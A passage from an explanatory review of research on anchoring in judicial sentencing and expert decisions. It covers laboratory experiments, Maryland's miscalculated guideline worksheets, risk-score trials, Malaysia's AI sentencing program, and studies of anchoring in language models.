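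The relevance of the number made little difference, and none of the gaps between those three rows is statistically significant. But the categories are rough. "Irrelevant" covers a heckler's shout and the television award, but also the inadmissible settlement offers, which do carry information, so 0.52 doesn't isolate the effect of meaningless numbers. "Relevant" covers reliable expert opinions, damage caps and awards in similar cases, and would presumably include a sentence proposed by a program built on past cases. The 0.65 for high versus low relevant numbers comes from only two effects.

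Middling anchors, not extreme ones, produced the largest effects in both kinds of experiment, although these differences were not significant either. A program that always proposes plausible sentences may therefore influence judges at least as much as one that proposes absurd ones.

### When the judge hears two numbers

Most sentencing experiments show the judge a single demand, while a real trial has at least two. Some psychologists have suspected that the prosecution benefits from making its demand first. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested this with 475 German law students and registered their predictions in advance.

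The students read a file on a man who had found his partner kissing another man in a bar and hit him on the head with a bottle. The victim died of a brain haemorrhage. The file contained police and medical reports, witness statements, the man's criminal record, the relevant law and closing speeches from both sides. Imhoff and Nickolaus varied the two demands and their order, and the students then wrote down a prison sentence. All figures in the table are in months.

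| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

The order of the demands made no difference. Adding 48 months to the prosecution's demand lengthened sentences by 13 to 15 months (*d* of about 0.6), and taking 48 months off the defence's demand shortened them by 17 or 18 months. Average sentences therefore rose and fell with the midpoint between the two demands (90 months in the first and last rows, 114 in the middle row).

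The students' sentences were far more scattered when the demands were 126 months apart than when they were 30 months apart, so individual students did not simply settle on the midpoint. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students started from the high number and others from the low one. The scatter would also grow if every student combined the two demands but each weighted them differently. Under either explanation, demands that are far apart make the sentence depend more on who is judging.

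The experimenters chose both demands, so the study leaves out an advantage the prosecution may have in practice. Englich reports that defence lawyers' recommendations drift toward the prosecutor's demand, apparently without their noticing. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced lawyers would be influenced this way. But they think a lawyer who asks for an acquittal may give up a useful counterweight, because that request gives the judge no competing prison term.

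### Does experience protect a judge?

There are good reasons to expect experience to make judges less susceptible to irrelevant numbers. An experienced judge knows what sentences other courts have given in similar cases, so she has other numbers to start from, and she has practice in setting irrelevant facts aside. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research outside the courtroom in which knowledge of the subject reduced anchoring but did not eliminate it.

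The evidence that experience protects against anchoring in court cases is weak. Anchors moved legal professionals less than laypeople in both columns of the meta-analysis, but the gaps are small and could be due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because the professionals include attorneys, arbitrators, trainees and law students as well as judges, and because it usually compares experiments that used different cases. Englich and her colleagues gave the same cases to novices and experienced judges, and found no less anchoring among the judges.

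According to Englich, the experienced judges felt much more certain of their sentences than the junior lawyers did, although the number had influenced both groups equally. A judge's assurance that she ignored a number is therefore poor evidence that it didn't influence her.

### How well the findings stand up to objections

The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The main weakness in the evidence is the small number of experienced judges tested. The experiment with judges who averaged more than 15 years on the job had only 16 participants. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate its *d* as 0.92, but the margin of error is wide enough to include zero. The journalist, random-demand and dice experiments had 42, 39 and 52 participants and produced effects between 0.71 and 0.83. All three only just reach statistical significance, a pattern that can also arise when researchers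 leave unsuccessful experiments unpublished.

The American experiments are larger. Those on the dismissal motion, the settlement talks, the truck loan and the television award each compared between 75 and 116 judges and found effects from 0.37 to 0.86. When Rachlinski and colleagues used the television award again in 2015, with about 150 judges in each comparison, the effects were only 0.33 for a low figure and 0.14 for a high one, and the latter was indistinguishable from zero. One would expect such a drop if the early results were somewhat inflated.

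A harder objection to answer is that the prosecutor's demand is informative. A prosecutor has read the file and knows the usual sentences, so a judge who moves toward the demand may only be giving a colleague's advice its due weight. Among the sentencing experiments with legal professionals, only the random-demand and dice experiments rule this out, and they had 91 participants in total.

A 2015 study by Glöckner and Englich compared relevant and irrelevant sentencing demands, but later authors disagree about its results. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite it as finding no anchoring from irrelevant numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 for irrelevant numbers and 1.49 for relevant ones in one of its experiments. Both readings suggest that a good part of the influence of a prosecutor's demand comes from its relevance, and this part of the influence may be partly justified.

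Critics also object that the cases are artificial. A real file can run to hundreds of pages, while most participants read a short summary in which any number stands out. In the meta-analysis, longer written cases produced slightly smaller effects, but recordings of mock trials showed no consistent reduction. Englich's materials were short, but she and her colleagues prepared them with legal experts, and the judges who read them considered them realistic and complete.

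In many of the German experiments, participants also had to say whether the demand was too high or too low before they passed sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that judges don't have to do this in court, and that the effect can disappear without the question. As evidence, they cite a 2005 study by Englich in which a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" But the students in their own study moved toward both demands without being asked the question. The objection is also weaker when software supplies the number, because a reviewer who must accept or change it has to consider whether it is too high or too low.

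Finally, the cases in these experiments were hypothetical. Imhoff and Nickolaus think it very likely that people read a hypothetical case less thoroughly than a real one and rely more on a convenient number. Prizes for accuracy have not reduced anchoring in general-knowledge experiments, but a prize is a weak substitute for being responsible for someone's liberty.

Real decisions also take longer than experimental ones, and juries discuss theirs. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study of videotaped deliberations by real juries, which concluded that the danger from lawyers' damages figures had been overstated. A judge sitting alone has no such discussion, and extra time may not help much, since Mussweiler and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which an anchor still had an effect a week later. Establishing how much the lack of real stakes matters requires not laboratory work but real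 cases in which the numbers varied by accident, as they did when Maryland courts miscalculated their sentencing guidelines.

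## How far do real courts follow a recommended number?

Judges in real courts usually move only part of the way toward a recommended sentence, and for some crimes they don't move measurably. The best evidence comes from Maryland, where clerical mistakes gave judges a wrong recommendation in about one case in ten. Risk scores, which many courts also use, have had modest effects. Nobody has yet run a randomised test of how an AI-recommended sentence changes the sentences that sitting judges impose.

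### Maryland's faulty worksheets

Maryland's sentencing guidelines are advisory. A judge must consider the recommended sentence but need not follow it. A prosecutor, probation agent or defence lawyer fills in a worksheet, scoring the crime and the offender's record and copying the matching range of sentences from a grid. The judge receives the worksheet after conviction. Judges did not have to justify a departure from the range, and fewer than half of their sentences fell inside it.

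Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, recalculated the recommendations for 17,052 men aged 18 to 35 whom Maryland courts sentenced for a single offence between 2001 and 2004. About 10 percent of the worksheets were wrong, with 936 too high and 778 too low. Most of the errors (1,588) came from copying the wrong range from the grid, while 100 came from copying the wrong seriousness score and 26 from adding up the points incorrectly. Measured from the middle of each range, the high errors averaged 27 months and the low errors 18, while the average correct recommendation was 45 months.

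These mistakes are useful because simply comparing sentences with recommendations can't show whether the recommendations influenced judges. Public alarm about crack cocaine, for example, could lead a sentencing commission to recommend longer terms and judges to impose them, even if no judge ever read a worksheet. A copying mistake changes the recommendation without changing the judge's other reasons to punish. Suppose two men have committed the same crime and have the same record, but one man's worksheet mistakenly recommends 36 months instead of 24. If men in his position get longer sentences on average, the mistake must be the cause.

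The argument works only if the mistakes were accidental, and they mostly appear to have been. They were more common for rare offences and, in drug cases, when the worksheet was completed by defence lawyers, who filled in few of them. But plea bargains in drug cases were associated with recommendations that were too high, so some "errors" might have been figures that the two sides had agreed on. If so, the worksheet should appear more influential in plea bargains than in other cases, but the estimated effect of high errors in drug cases was slightly smaller in plea bargains.

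Bushway and colleagues split each recommendation into a correct part and a mistaken part:

sentence in days = *a* × correct months + *b* × months added by mistake − *c* × months left out by mistake + other features of the case

*b* and *c* would be zero if judges ignored the worksheets or caught every mistake, and would equal *a* if judges responded to a wrong month exactly as they did to a right one. The table shows the estimated change in the sentence, in days.

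| | Drug crimes | Violent crimes | Property crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct month | +11.8 | +21.5 | +13.0 |
| Each month added by mistake | +6.1 | +12.6 | +0.5 |
| Each month left out by mistake | −6.7 | −21.7 | −2.1 |

In drug cases, a recommendation that was a year too high added about 73 days to the sentence. The worksheet therefore accounts for roughly half of the overall link between recommendations and sentences. The other half presumably reflects judges' agreement with the guidelines about what a crime deserves. As a check, Bushway and colleagues treated 1,752 randomly chosen correct worksheets as if they contained errors. The invented extra months had no less effect than the other months, so the smaller effect of real errors does not seem to be a statistical artefact.

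Neither kind of mistake had a detectable effect in property cases. Bushway and colleagues suggest that the judges knew the usual sentences, because many had previously served in lower courts that handle a lot of property crime. Their explanation is plausible, but they found only mixed support for it when they compared common offences with rare ones. The estimated effect of leaving months out is also so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as in drug cases.

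In violent cases, a month left out of the recommendation by mistake shortened the sentence by as much as a correct month would have lengthened it, while a month added by mistake had only about 60 percent of that effect. Judges may have been more reluctant to impose a term that looked too long than one that looked too short. But the finding rests on 94 worksheets that were too high and 132 that were too low. The difference also disappears in cases settled by plea bargain, where a month added or left out changed the sentence by about 14 days.

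The study shows that the recommended number influenced sentences, but not that anchoring was the cause. A judge who assumed the worksheet was correct and thought she should respect it would have produced the same results. The number may also have influenced the lawyers rather than the judge. About seven in ten cases ended in plea bargains, and lawyers in Maryland negotiate with the worksheet in front of them, so a copying mistake could have shaped a deal that the judge then approved.

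Parole boards, which can see the worksheet in the offender's file, may have offset part of the effect. In drug cases, each month added by mistake still led to about three more days in prison, but in violent cases, where the mistakes had moved sentences most, they had no detectable effect on time served. Among offenders with equally long sentences for violent crimes, those whose worksheets had been too high seemed to serve about three days less for each added month, though none of these reductions was statistically significant.

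### Federal guidelines since 2005

The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, but judges must still calculate the recommended range before they choose a sentence. Merchant reports in *A World Without Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) that the US Sentencing Commission has found a "gravitational pull" toward the bottom of the range. Judges who stay within the range choose its minimum 58 percent of the time, and those who leave it are nearly 21 times more likely to go below it than above.

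Many sentences fall exactly on a boundary of the guideline range, which would be hard to explain if judges ignored the guidelines. The insufficient adjustment theory predicts this pattern for judges who find the range too harsh, since they would move down from it and stop at the first figure they could defend. But a judge who had independently settled on a shorter term and preferred to stay inside the range would choose the same number.

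Merchant looked for cases in which federal judges had no guideline to start from. Child abuse on tribal land, for example, can reach federal court as a state offence that has no federal guideline. The judge is supposed to use the guideline for the most similar federal crime, such as assault, or to sentence without one if no federal crime is similar enough. Judges disagree about whether the assault guidelines fit, so they have sentenced some people with a recommended range and others without one for much the same crime.

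Merchant found 41 sentences for physical child abuse from fiscal years 2016 to 2021. The 27 with a guideline averaged 23.3 months, and the 14 without one averaged 46.9. Felony drunk-driving sentences were 37 percent longer without a guideline. Sentences without guidelines also varied more. Two fathers had each admitted negligently endangering a child who died. One received 180 months, and the other received 24 months, although he had also admitted a history of physical abuse.

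Anchoring could produce this gap. The assault guideline recommends as little as zero months for a typical first offender in these cases, and the aggravated assault guideline starts at about 21 months, so either could lead a judge who would otherwise have chosen four years to give a shorter sentence. But judges chose whether to use a guideline, and may have set it aside when the abuse seemed too serious for it. Merchant graded the cases for severity and still found a gap. However, one of the groups had only 14 sentences, so a few unusual cases can change its average a lot.

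A recommended number may also match the sentence because lawyers chose the sentence first. Merchant describes lawyers who agree on a sentence and then assemble a guideline calculation that leads to it.

A simpler explanation than anchoring for the wider spread is that judges without a guideline often don't know what other courts have done. In one case a judge sentenced a man to 300 months for child abuse, when the national average for such an offence was between 35 and 60 months. Neither the lawyers nor the courts had that average, because nobody had compiled it. A guideline might have pulled the judge toward its number, but it would also have given him information he needed about other courts' sentences.

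### Risk scores before trial and at sentencing

Many American courts use a different kind of number, a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool rates each of these two risks on a six-point scale and gives a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a promise to return or to demand cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff numbered the cases in order of arrival, so which cases came to the judge with a score was practically random.

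Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9 percent of 943 cases when they did not see it and in 75.5 percent of 948 cases when they did. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is probably real but small. When the tool recommended cash bail, the share of people who had to pay it rose from 43 percent when judges did not see the recommendation to 52 percent when they did. When the tool recommended release, that share fell from 15 to 11 percent. Overall, judges demanded cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the tool, and seeing its recommendation did not make their decisions more accurate.

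The trial may have understated the tool's influence. A judge who sees scores in half of her cases may learn which defendants get high ones and apply that knowledge in the other half, which would make the two groups look more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges based on the Dane County data to show that design choices in such a trial can change the measured effect. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, to look for better ways of scoring defendants.

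Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. A nonviolent offender with a low enough score gets a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just on either side of the cutoff, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

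The judges departed from the tool in a consistent way, by showing more leniency to young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gives them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. Judges could evidently resist the tool when they had a firm reason to, although they did not cancel its effect entirely.

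Judges also seemed to use the scores less over the years, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges did not find them useful. They may also not have understood the scores well. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges called themselves very familiar with the tool.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions that also found an effect. A recommendation for an alternative to jail made that outcome 16 percent more likely in drug cases, 11 percent in fraud and 6 percent in larceny, and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average. Judges were less willing to follow such recommendations for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac similarly found that racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most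 to the tool.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most. They see no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools.

This conclusion may not apply to software that recommends a prison term. A judge can adjust up or down from a recommended nine months, but a risk level of 4 out of 6 gives her no starting point until someone converts it into months. She may also accept the score completely and still give a light sentence, since risk is only one of the factors she must weigh. The law can further limit the score's effect on the sentence. Under the state supreme court's 2016 Loomis ruling, Wisconsin judges may consult a risk score but may not use it to decide how severe a sentence should be.

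One result from Virginia fits this explanation. For sex offenders, a score above a certain cutoff did change the months recommended on the judge's guideline form, by raising the upper end of the sentencing range. Offenders just above the cutoff received sentences 34 percent longer than those just below it. The comparison with nonviolent offenders is loose, however, because the crimes differ and a high score also labels the person as dangerous. Researchers have not yet run a proper test, which would give judges the same prediction either as a score or as a recommended term.

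### Malaysia's sentencing program

Malaysia's program recommends a punishment in months or in ringgit. A state-owned company in Sarawak built it on sentences from 2014 to 2019 and removed race from the data, Chandran reports in *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*. The pilot in Sabah and Sarawak covered drug possession and rape, and courts in Kuala Lumpur began using the program for 20 types of crime in mid-2021. In December 2025, Chief Justice Wan Ahmad Farid Wan Salleh said that judges were "not bound" by its suggestions and that the judiciary was exploring its use in Peninsular Malaysia, according to Malay Mail (2025). However, people can still be anchored by a number they know they are free to ignore.

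The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice lists three cases in which courts disclosed the recommendation:

| Case | Offence | Recommended | Imposed | On appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis (2020) | 0.01 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 12 months | Reduced, without explanation |
| Adrian Kheung (2021) | Causing hurt | Fine of RM800 to 1,000 | Fine of RM1,800 | None reported |
| Sukerdi (2025) | 0.07 g of methamphetamine | 10 months | 10 months | Upheld |

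The fine in Adrian Kheung's case was RM1,800, which is 80 percent above the top of the recommended range, but this alone does not show how much the recommendation influenced the magistrate. That depends on what the fine would have been without it. If the magistrate would have chosen RM1,800 anyway, the weight of advice was zero. If the magistrate would have chosen RM3,000, seeing the screen moved the fine 60 percent of the way toward RM1,000. If the magistrate had RM1,200 in mind, he or she may have raised it to avoid seeming to obey a machine.

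Sukerdi's ten-month sentence is as ambiguous as the nine-month one imposed in Kota Kinabalu. Sukerdi argued on appeal that the recommended term was excessive, but the High Court upheld it because the magistrate had applied the correct sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. A magistrate could meet that standard with sincere reasons that they thought of only after seeing the recommended number.

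According to Chandran, some judges in Sabah and Sarawak went below the program's recommendation because of mitigating circumstances and others went above it to deter crime, so they were not copying every figure. But the count showing that they followed the program in a third of cases also lacks a comparison group. In Dane County, judges matched about 70 percent of the recommendations they had never seen, so almost all of the agreement with the tool would have happened without it. Some agreement is likely in Malaysia too, because the program was trained on the same courts' earlier sentences. The program may have changed nothing if judges would have matched a third of its recommendations unaided, but it changed many sentences if they would have matched only one in ten.

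### The experiment nobody has run

No published study has randomly assigned sitting judges to see or not see an AI-recommended sentence and then compared the sentences they gave. The University of Sydney announced a related project in *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025), but that project studies what Malaysian judges and other practitioners think of the technology. Several recent studies come close in other ways.

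*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and AI models gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But the judges never saw the models' figures, so the study can't show whether they would have adjusted their sentences toward those figures. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, studied decisions, including sentencing, in which a person reviews an algorithm's recommendation. Their 7,651 participants evaluated the fairness of such decisions rather than making them.

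The largest trial of AI with working judges took place in Pakistan and did not involve recommended numbers. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in its use, another received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and a third received the general training alone. Judges used the assistant mainly for legal research and help with drafting. A district with a typical number of judges who had both the assistant and the training in its use resolved about 6 percent more cases a year.

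Malaysia could run the missing experiment with its existing software. The program could calculate a sentence in every case but display it in only a random half, much as court staff in Dane County did with the risk scores. The difference between the two halves would show how far the recommendation moved sentences, and the cases where it was hidden would show how often judges choose the same sentence as the program without seeing it.

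### Why the effects look smaller in court than in the laboratory

The gap between real courts and laboratory experiments is smaller than it first appears. In Maryland drug cases, each month of error in the recommended sentence changed the actual sentence by six days, an anchoring index of about 0.2. In violent cases, the index was about 0.4 when the error added months to the recommendation and 0.7 when it left months out, compared with 0.35 among experienced German judges who read a student's sentencing demand. Only the drug and property results were clearly weaker than those in the laboratory, where publication bias has probably inflated the effects.

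An average of six days may also hide a stronger effect. If judges or lawyers noticed and disregarded half of the mistakes, the mistakes they missed must have moved sentences by about 12 days a month, the full effect of a correct recommendation. The smaller effect in drug cases could mean that every judge partly resisted the number, or that some people caught the mistake and everyone else followed the worksheet as usual.

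Maryland's judges also had other numbers to rely on. They had heard from both sides, and many had sentenced similar offenders before, though years of correct worksheets may have taught them what a normal sentence is. The study measures only the effect of a single wrong worksheet. The guidelines' influence on judges' idea of a normal sentence could be much larger.

The type of decision also affects whether a study can detect a recommendation's influence. If a judge moves a prison term two months toward the recommendation, the shift will appear in the data. But if she is choosing between release and cash bail, a recommendation may make her somewhat more worried about a defendant but not enough to demand bail, and the study will record no effect.

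Irrelevant influences still affect judges in real cases, although real responsibility might also make them more careful. In *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) studied felony sentences in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. After judges sentenced someone for first-degree murder, their sentences for other defendants were 13 percent longer. The increase was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge. The long murder sentence may have acted as an anchor, or the murder case may have left judges in a more punitive mood.

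## What happens when the number comes from an AI model?

Experts who see an AI model's estimate tend to settle somewhere between it and their own. Pathologists gave a model's number somewhat less weight than their own first estimate, and almost equal weight when they had little time. But admissions officers at an American university made much the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw. If the number comes from a language model, a demand in the case file can shift it before the reviewer sees it.

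### Pathologists and a model that was often wrong

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's prediction. The percentage matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers used a working model's predictions rather than invented ones, and these were very accurate for about half the images and substantially wrong for the rest.

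The experts were more accurate with the model. When they had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, although some of this may reflect practice, since everyone used the model in the second round. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts followed the model across the study's 25 percent threshold, the minimum needed for one common test. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or 7 percent of all assisted estimates.

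Rosbach and colleagues also calculated how much the first estimate and the model's number each contributed to the final figure:

| Assisted estimates | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the model's number |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Model closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Model further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

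The last two rows suggest that the experts could tell good advice from bad, because someone who always moved 44 percent of the way to the model's number would show the same weight in both rows. The screen didn't show which predictions were accurate, so the experts would have had to check the number against the image.

However, some of this difference would appear even if the experts never saw the model's number. Suppose the true figure is 40 percent, an expert first says 60 and the model says 45. The study counts this as good advice. If she looks again two weeks later, without seeing the model's number, and says 40, she will seem to have followed the model and gone past it. Now suppose she first says 45 and the model says 60, which counts as bad advice. If she again says 40 on the second look, she will seem to have rejected the model. A correct second estimate always produces a weight above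 0.5 for good advice and below 0.5 for bad advice, because good advice is by definition closer to the truth than the first estimate was.

The overall weight of 0.44 has a similar weakness and probably overstates the model's influence. The model's number and an expert's second judgment both track the true percentage, so they would agree to some extent even without the model's influence. The study had no group that judged the images twice without the model, so we can't tell how much.

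The weight of 0.30 on bad advice is better evidence of anchoring, because looking at the image again gave the experts less reason to move toward those numbers. They seem to have judged the image partly independently, but a poor number still affected the result.

### Time pressure, experience and confidence

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. The time limit raised the weight they gave the model's number from 0.41 to 0.48. They did not abandon correct answers more often under the limit, but when they did, their average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. The error comparison is rough because it rests on 19 cases in each condition.

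Relying more on the model may have been sensible. Without the model, the time limit raised the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 15.3, and people should give more weight to advice when their own estimates become less reliable. Suppose the model's average error was also 13.6 points and its errors were unrelated to the experts'. If we use these averages in place of error spreads in the formula, the best weight for the model's advice would rise from 0.50 to 0.56, an increase nearly as large as the one observed. Greater reliance under time pressure therefore does not by itself show that hurried people adjust too little.

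More experienced experts relied on the model less. On a 0-to-1 scale of reliance, those with over 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. This differs from the German sentencing experiments, in which experience didn't protect judges from anchoring, but only two of the 28 experts were in the least experienced group. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced people may also ignore accurate advice, so lower reliance isn't always better.

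Experts who felt confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less, but those who felt confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale with the model's help. The experts rated their confidence in the assisted estimates after seeing the model's number, so ending up close to it may have made them feel surer.

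Attitudes to AI and the effort of making a change also affect whether people correct an AI's number. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants could see the correct figure in the report, so this looks more like automation bias than anchoring. An insurance office could create the same problem if adjusters can approve the software's value with one click but must fill in a form to change it.

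### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, compared advice attributed to three sources. In an online game, 69 participants on a university course acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They made a first forecast, saw a recommendation and made a final forecast. The experimenters had fixed the recommendations in advance and presented them as coming from the city's own software ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

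| Source named on the screen | Fitted weight | 95% confidence interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

Enterprise AI ranks first by the fitted weight and last by the average. The fitted weight is the single value that best describes all the forecasts together, so it depends most on rounds in which the recommendation was far from the first forecast. The average treats participants equally and leaves out rounds in which the recommendation was very close to the first forecast. The intervals overlap almost completely. Each source also advised on different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so even a clear difference might have come from the tasks.

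When participants saw both AI recommendations, the fitted weights were 0.37 for enterprise AI, 0.28 for personal AI and 0.35 for their own first forecast. Their own forecast also had a weight of 0.35 when enterprise AI was the only adviser. Adding personal AI therefore seems to have reduced the weight on enterprise AI and not on participants' own judgment, although with so few rounds this is only suggestive.

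People can also trust AI more without following it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with either a language model or another person. They rated the model as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. But those who talked to the model donated about as much as those who talked to a person or received no advice. Since neither adviser changed donations, the experiment can't show whether a number that does influence people would have a greater effect if they were told it came from an AI.

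People's beliefs about an adviser's quality have a better-documented effect. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, people moved further toward advisers who seemed good than toward those who seemed poor. Calling a court's program "AI" may therefore influence judges less than calling it accurate. A clean test would present the same number for the same case and change only the name of the source.

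### From COMPAS to college admissions

An early experiment on courtroom algorithms found a strong anchoring effect. Lay participants recruited online read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and rated each one's risk of reoffending. One group saw scores three points lower than those from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment program, and another saw scores three points higher. The first group's ratings averaged 3.88 and the second's averaged 5.96, an anchoring index of about 0.57. In a companion experiment, seeing the real COMPAS scores did not make participants' predictions more accurate, even though the program outperformed them.

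Those participants had no professional experience, read only a few lines about each defendant and bore no responsibility for the outcome. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested professionals making real decisions. A selective American university let the researchers build two models that used past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission, scored from 1 to 10. One model learned from a single year of applications and the other from two. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. A random draw decided which model's score the admissions officers saw.

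This design avoids the ethical problem of deliberately lowering a score, which could deny someone a place. Each applicant received a score that the university could reasonably have used anyway. Because officers saw a score for every applicant, the design also isolates the effect of the particular number.

Where the models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average. Officers admitted roughly 4.0 percent of these applicants when they saw the lower score and 4.4 percent when they saw the higher one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the scores moved further apart. Lee and colleagues also found no effect among applicants who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

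This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a modest one. The confidence interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points. With an admission rate of 4 percent, an increase that large would mean a quarter more places for applicants who happened to get the higher score.

Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or relied on it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters. They had to answer yes or no, which can hide a small change of opinion, as it can in decisions about cash bail.

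Other field research also suggests that professionals can resist a bad score. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare hotline whose software sometimes displayed the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

### Can a number in the file anchor the model?

The sentencing program in Malaysia uses a few facts, such as the weight of the drug and the defendant's record. The prosecutor's demand isn't one of its inputs, so it can't shift the program's recommendation in a particular case, though earlier demands may have shaped the sentences the program was trained on. A language model given the whole case file also receives the demand, which could shift its recommendation.

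*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) adapted the loaded-dice experiment for Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. Jev was told the sum of two dice, given a description of a shoplifting case and asked to rate the sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Over 500 responses to each sum, its average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice totaled 3 and 6.55 months when they totaled 9. The lawyers in the original experiment averaged 5.28 and 7.81 months. The anchoring index is therefore about 0.05 for Jev and 0.42 for the lawyers.

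The comparison probably makes Jev look less susceptible to anchoring than it is. The lawyers wrote the number down as the prosecutor's demand and had to consider whether it was too high or too low, while Jev only received a sentence about dice. Jev also spread its probabilities widely across the scale, which keeps the average close to the middle, at 6 months.

Tests of language models have produced larger effects. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an anchoring effect in all ten models it covers. On the study's own scale, the shift was 7.6 for GLM-5, 9.6 for Claude Fable 5, 26.0 for Claude Opus 5, 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 66.0 for MiniMax M2.5. An insurer that switches models may therefore change how much a demand in the file influences the recommended number.

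Researchers disagree about whether better models are less susceptible to anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites one study that found less anchoring in larger models and in those that reason step by step, and another that found anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when researchers told them to ignore the number. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, older open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on the wheel-of-fortune question and variations on it, and found mostly positive shifts that varied a lot between models.

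Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up their tests. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combines nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for discarding outliers to produce 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment. A single published figure for "anchoring in language models" is therefore weak evidence of how strongly an anchor will affect a particular model reading a particular claim file.

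In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the anchoring effect to internal connections in Qwen and Llama models with seven to eight billion parameters. High and low anchors affected a model's answer through much the same connections. Further training changed which connections mattered most, so a developer can't assume that a finding about a base model still holds for the finished product.

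Models do not share every human weakness. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A legally irrelevant, sympathetic portrait of the defendant influenced the judges but not the model.

### Partisan numbers

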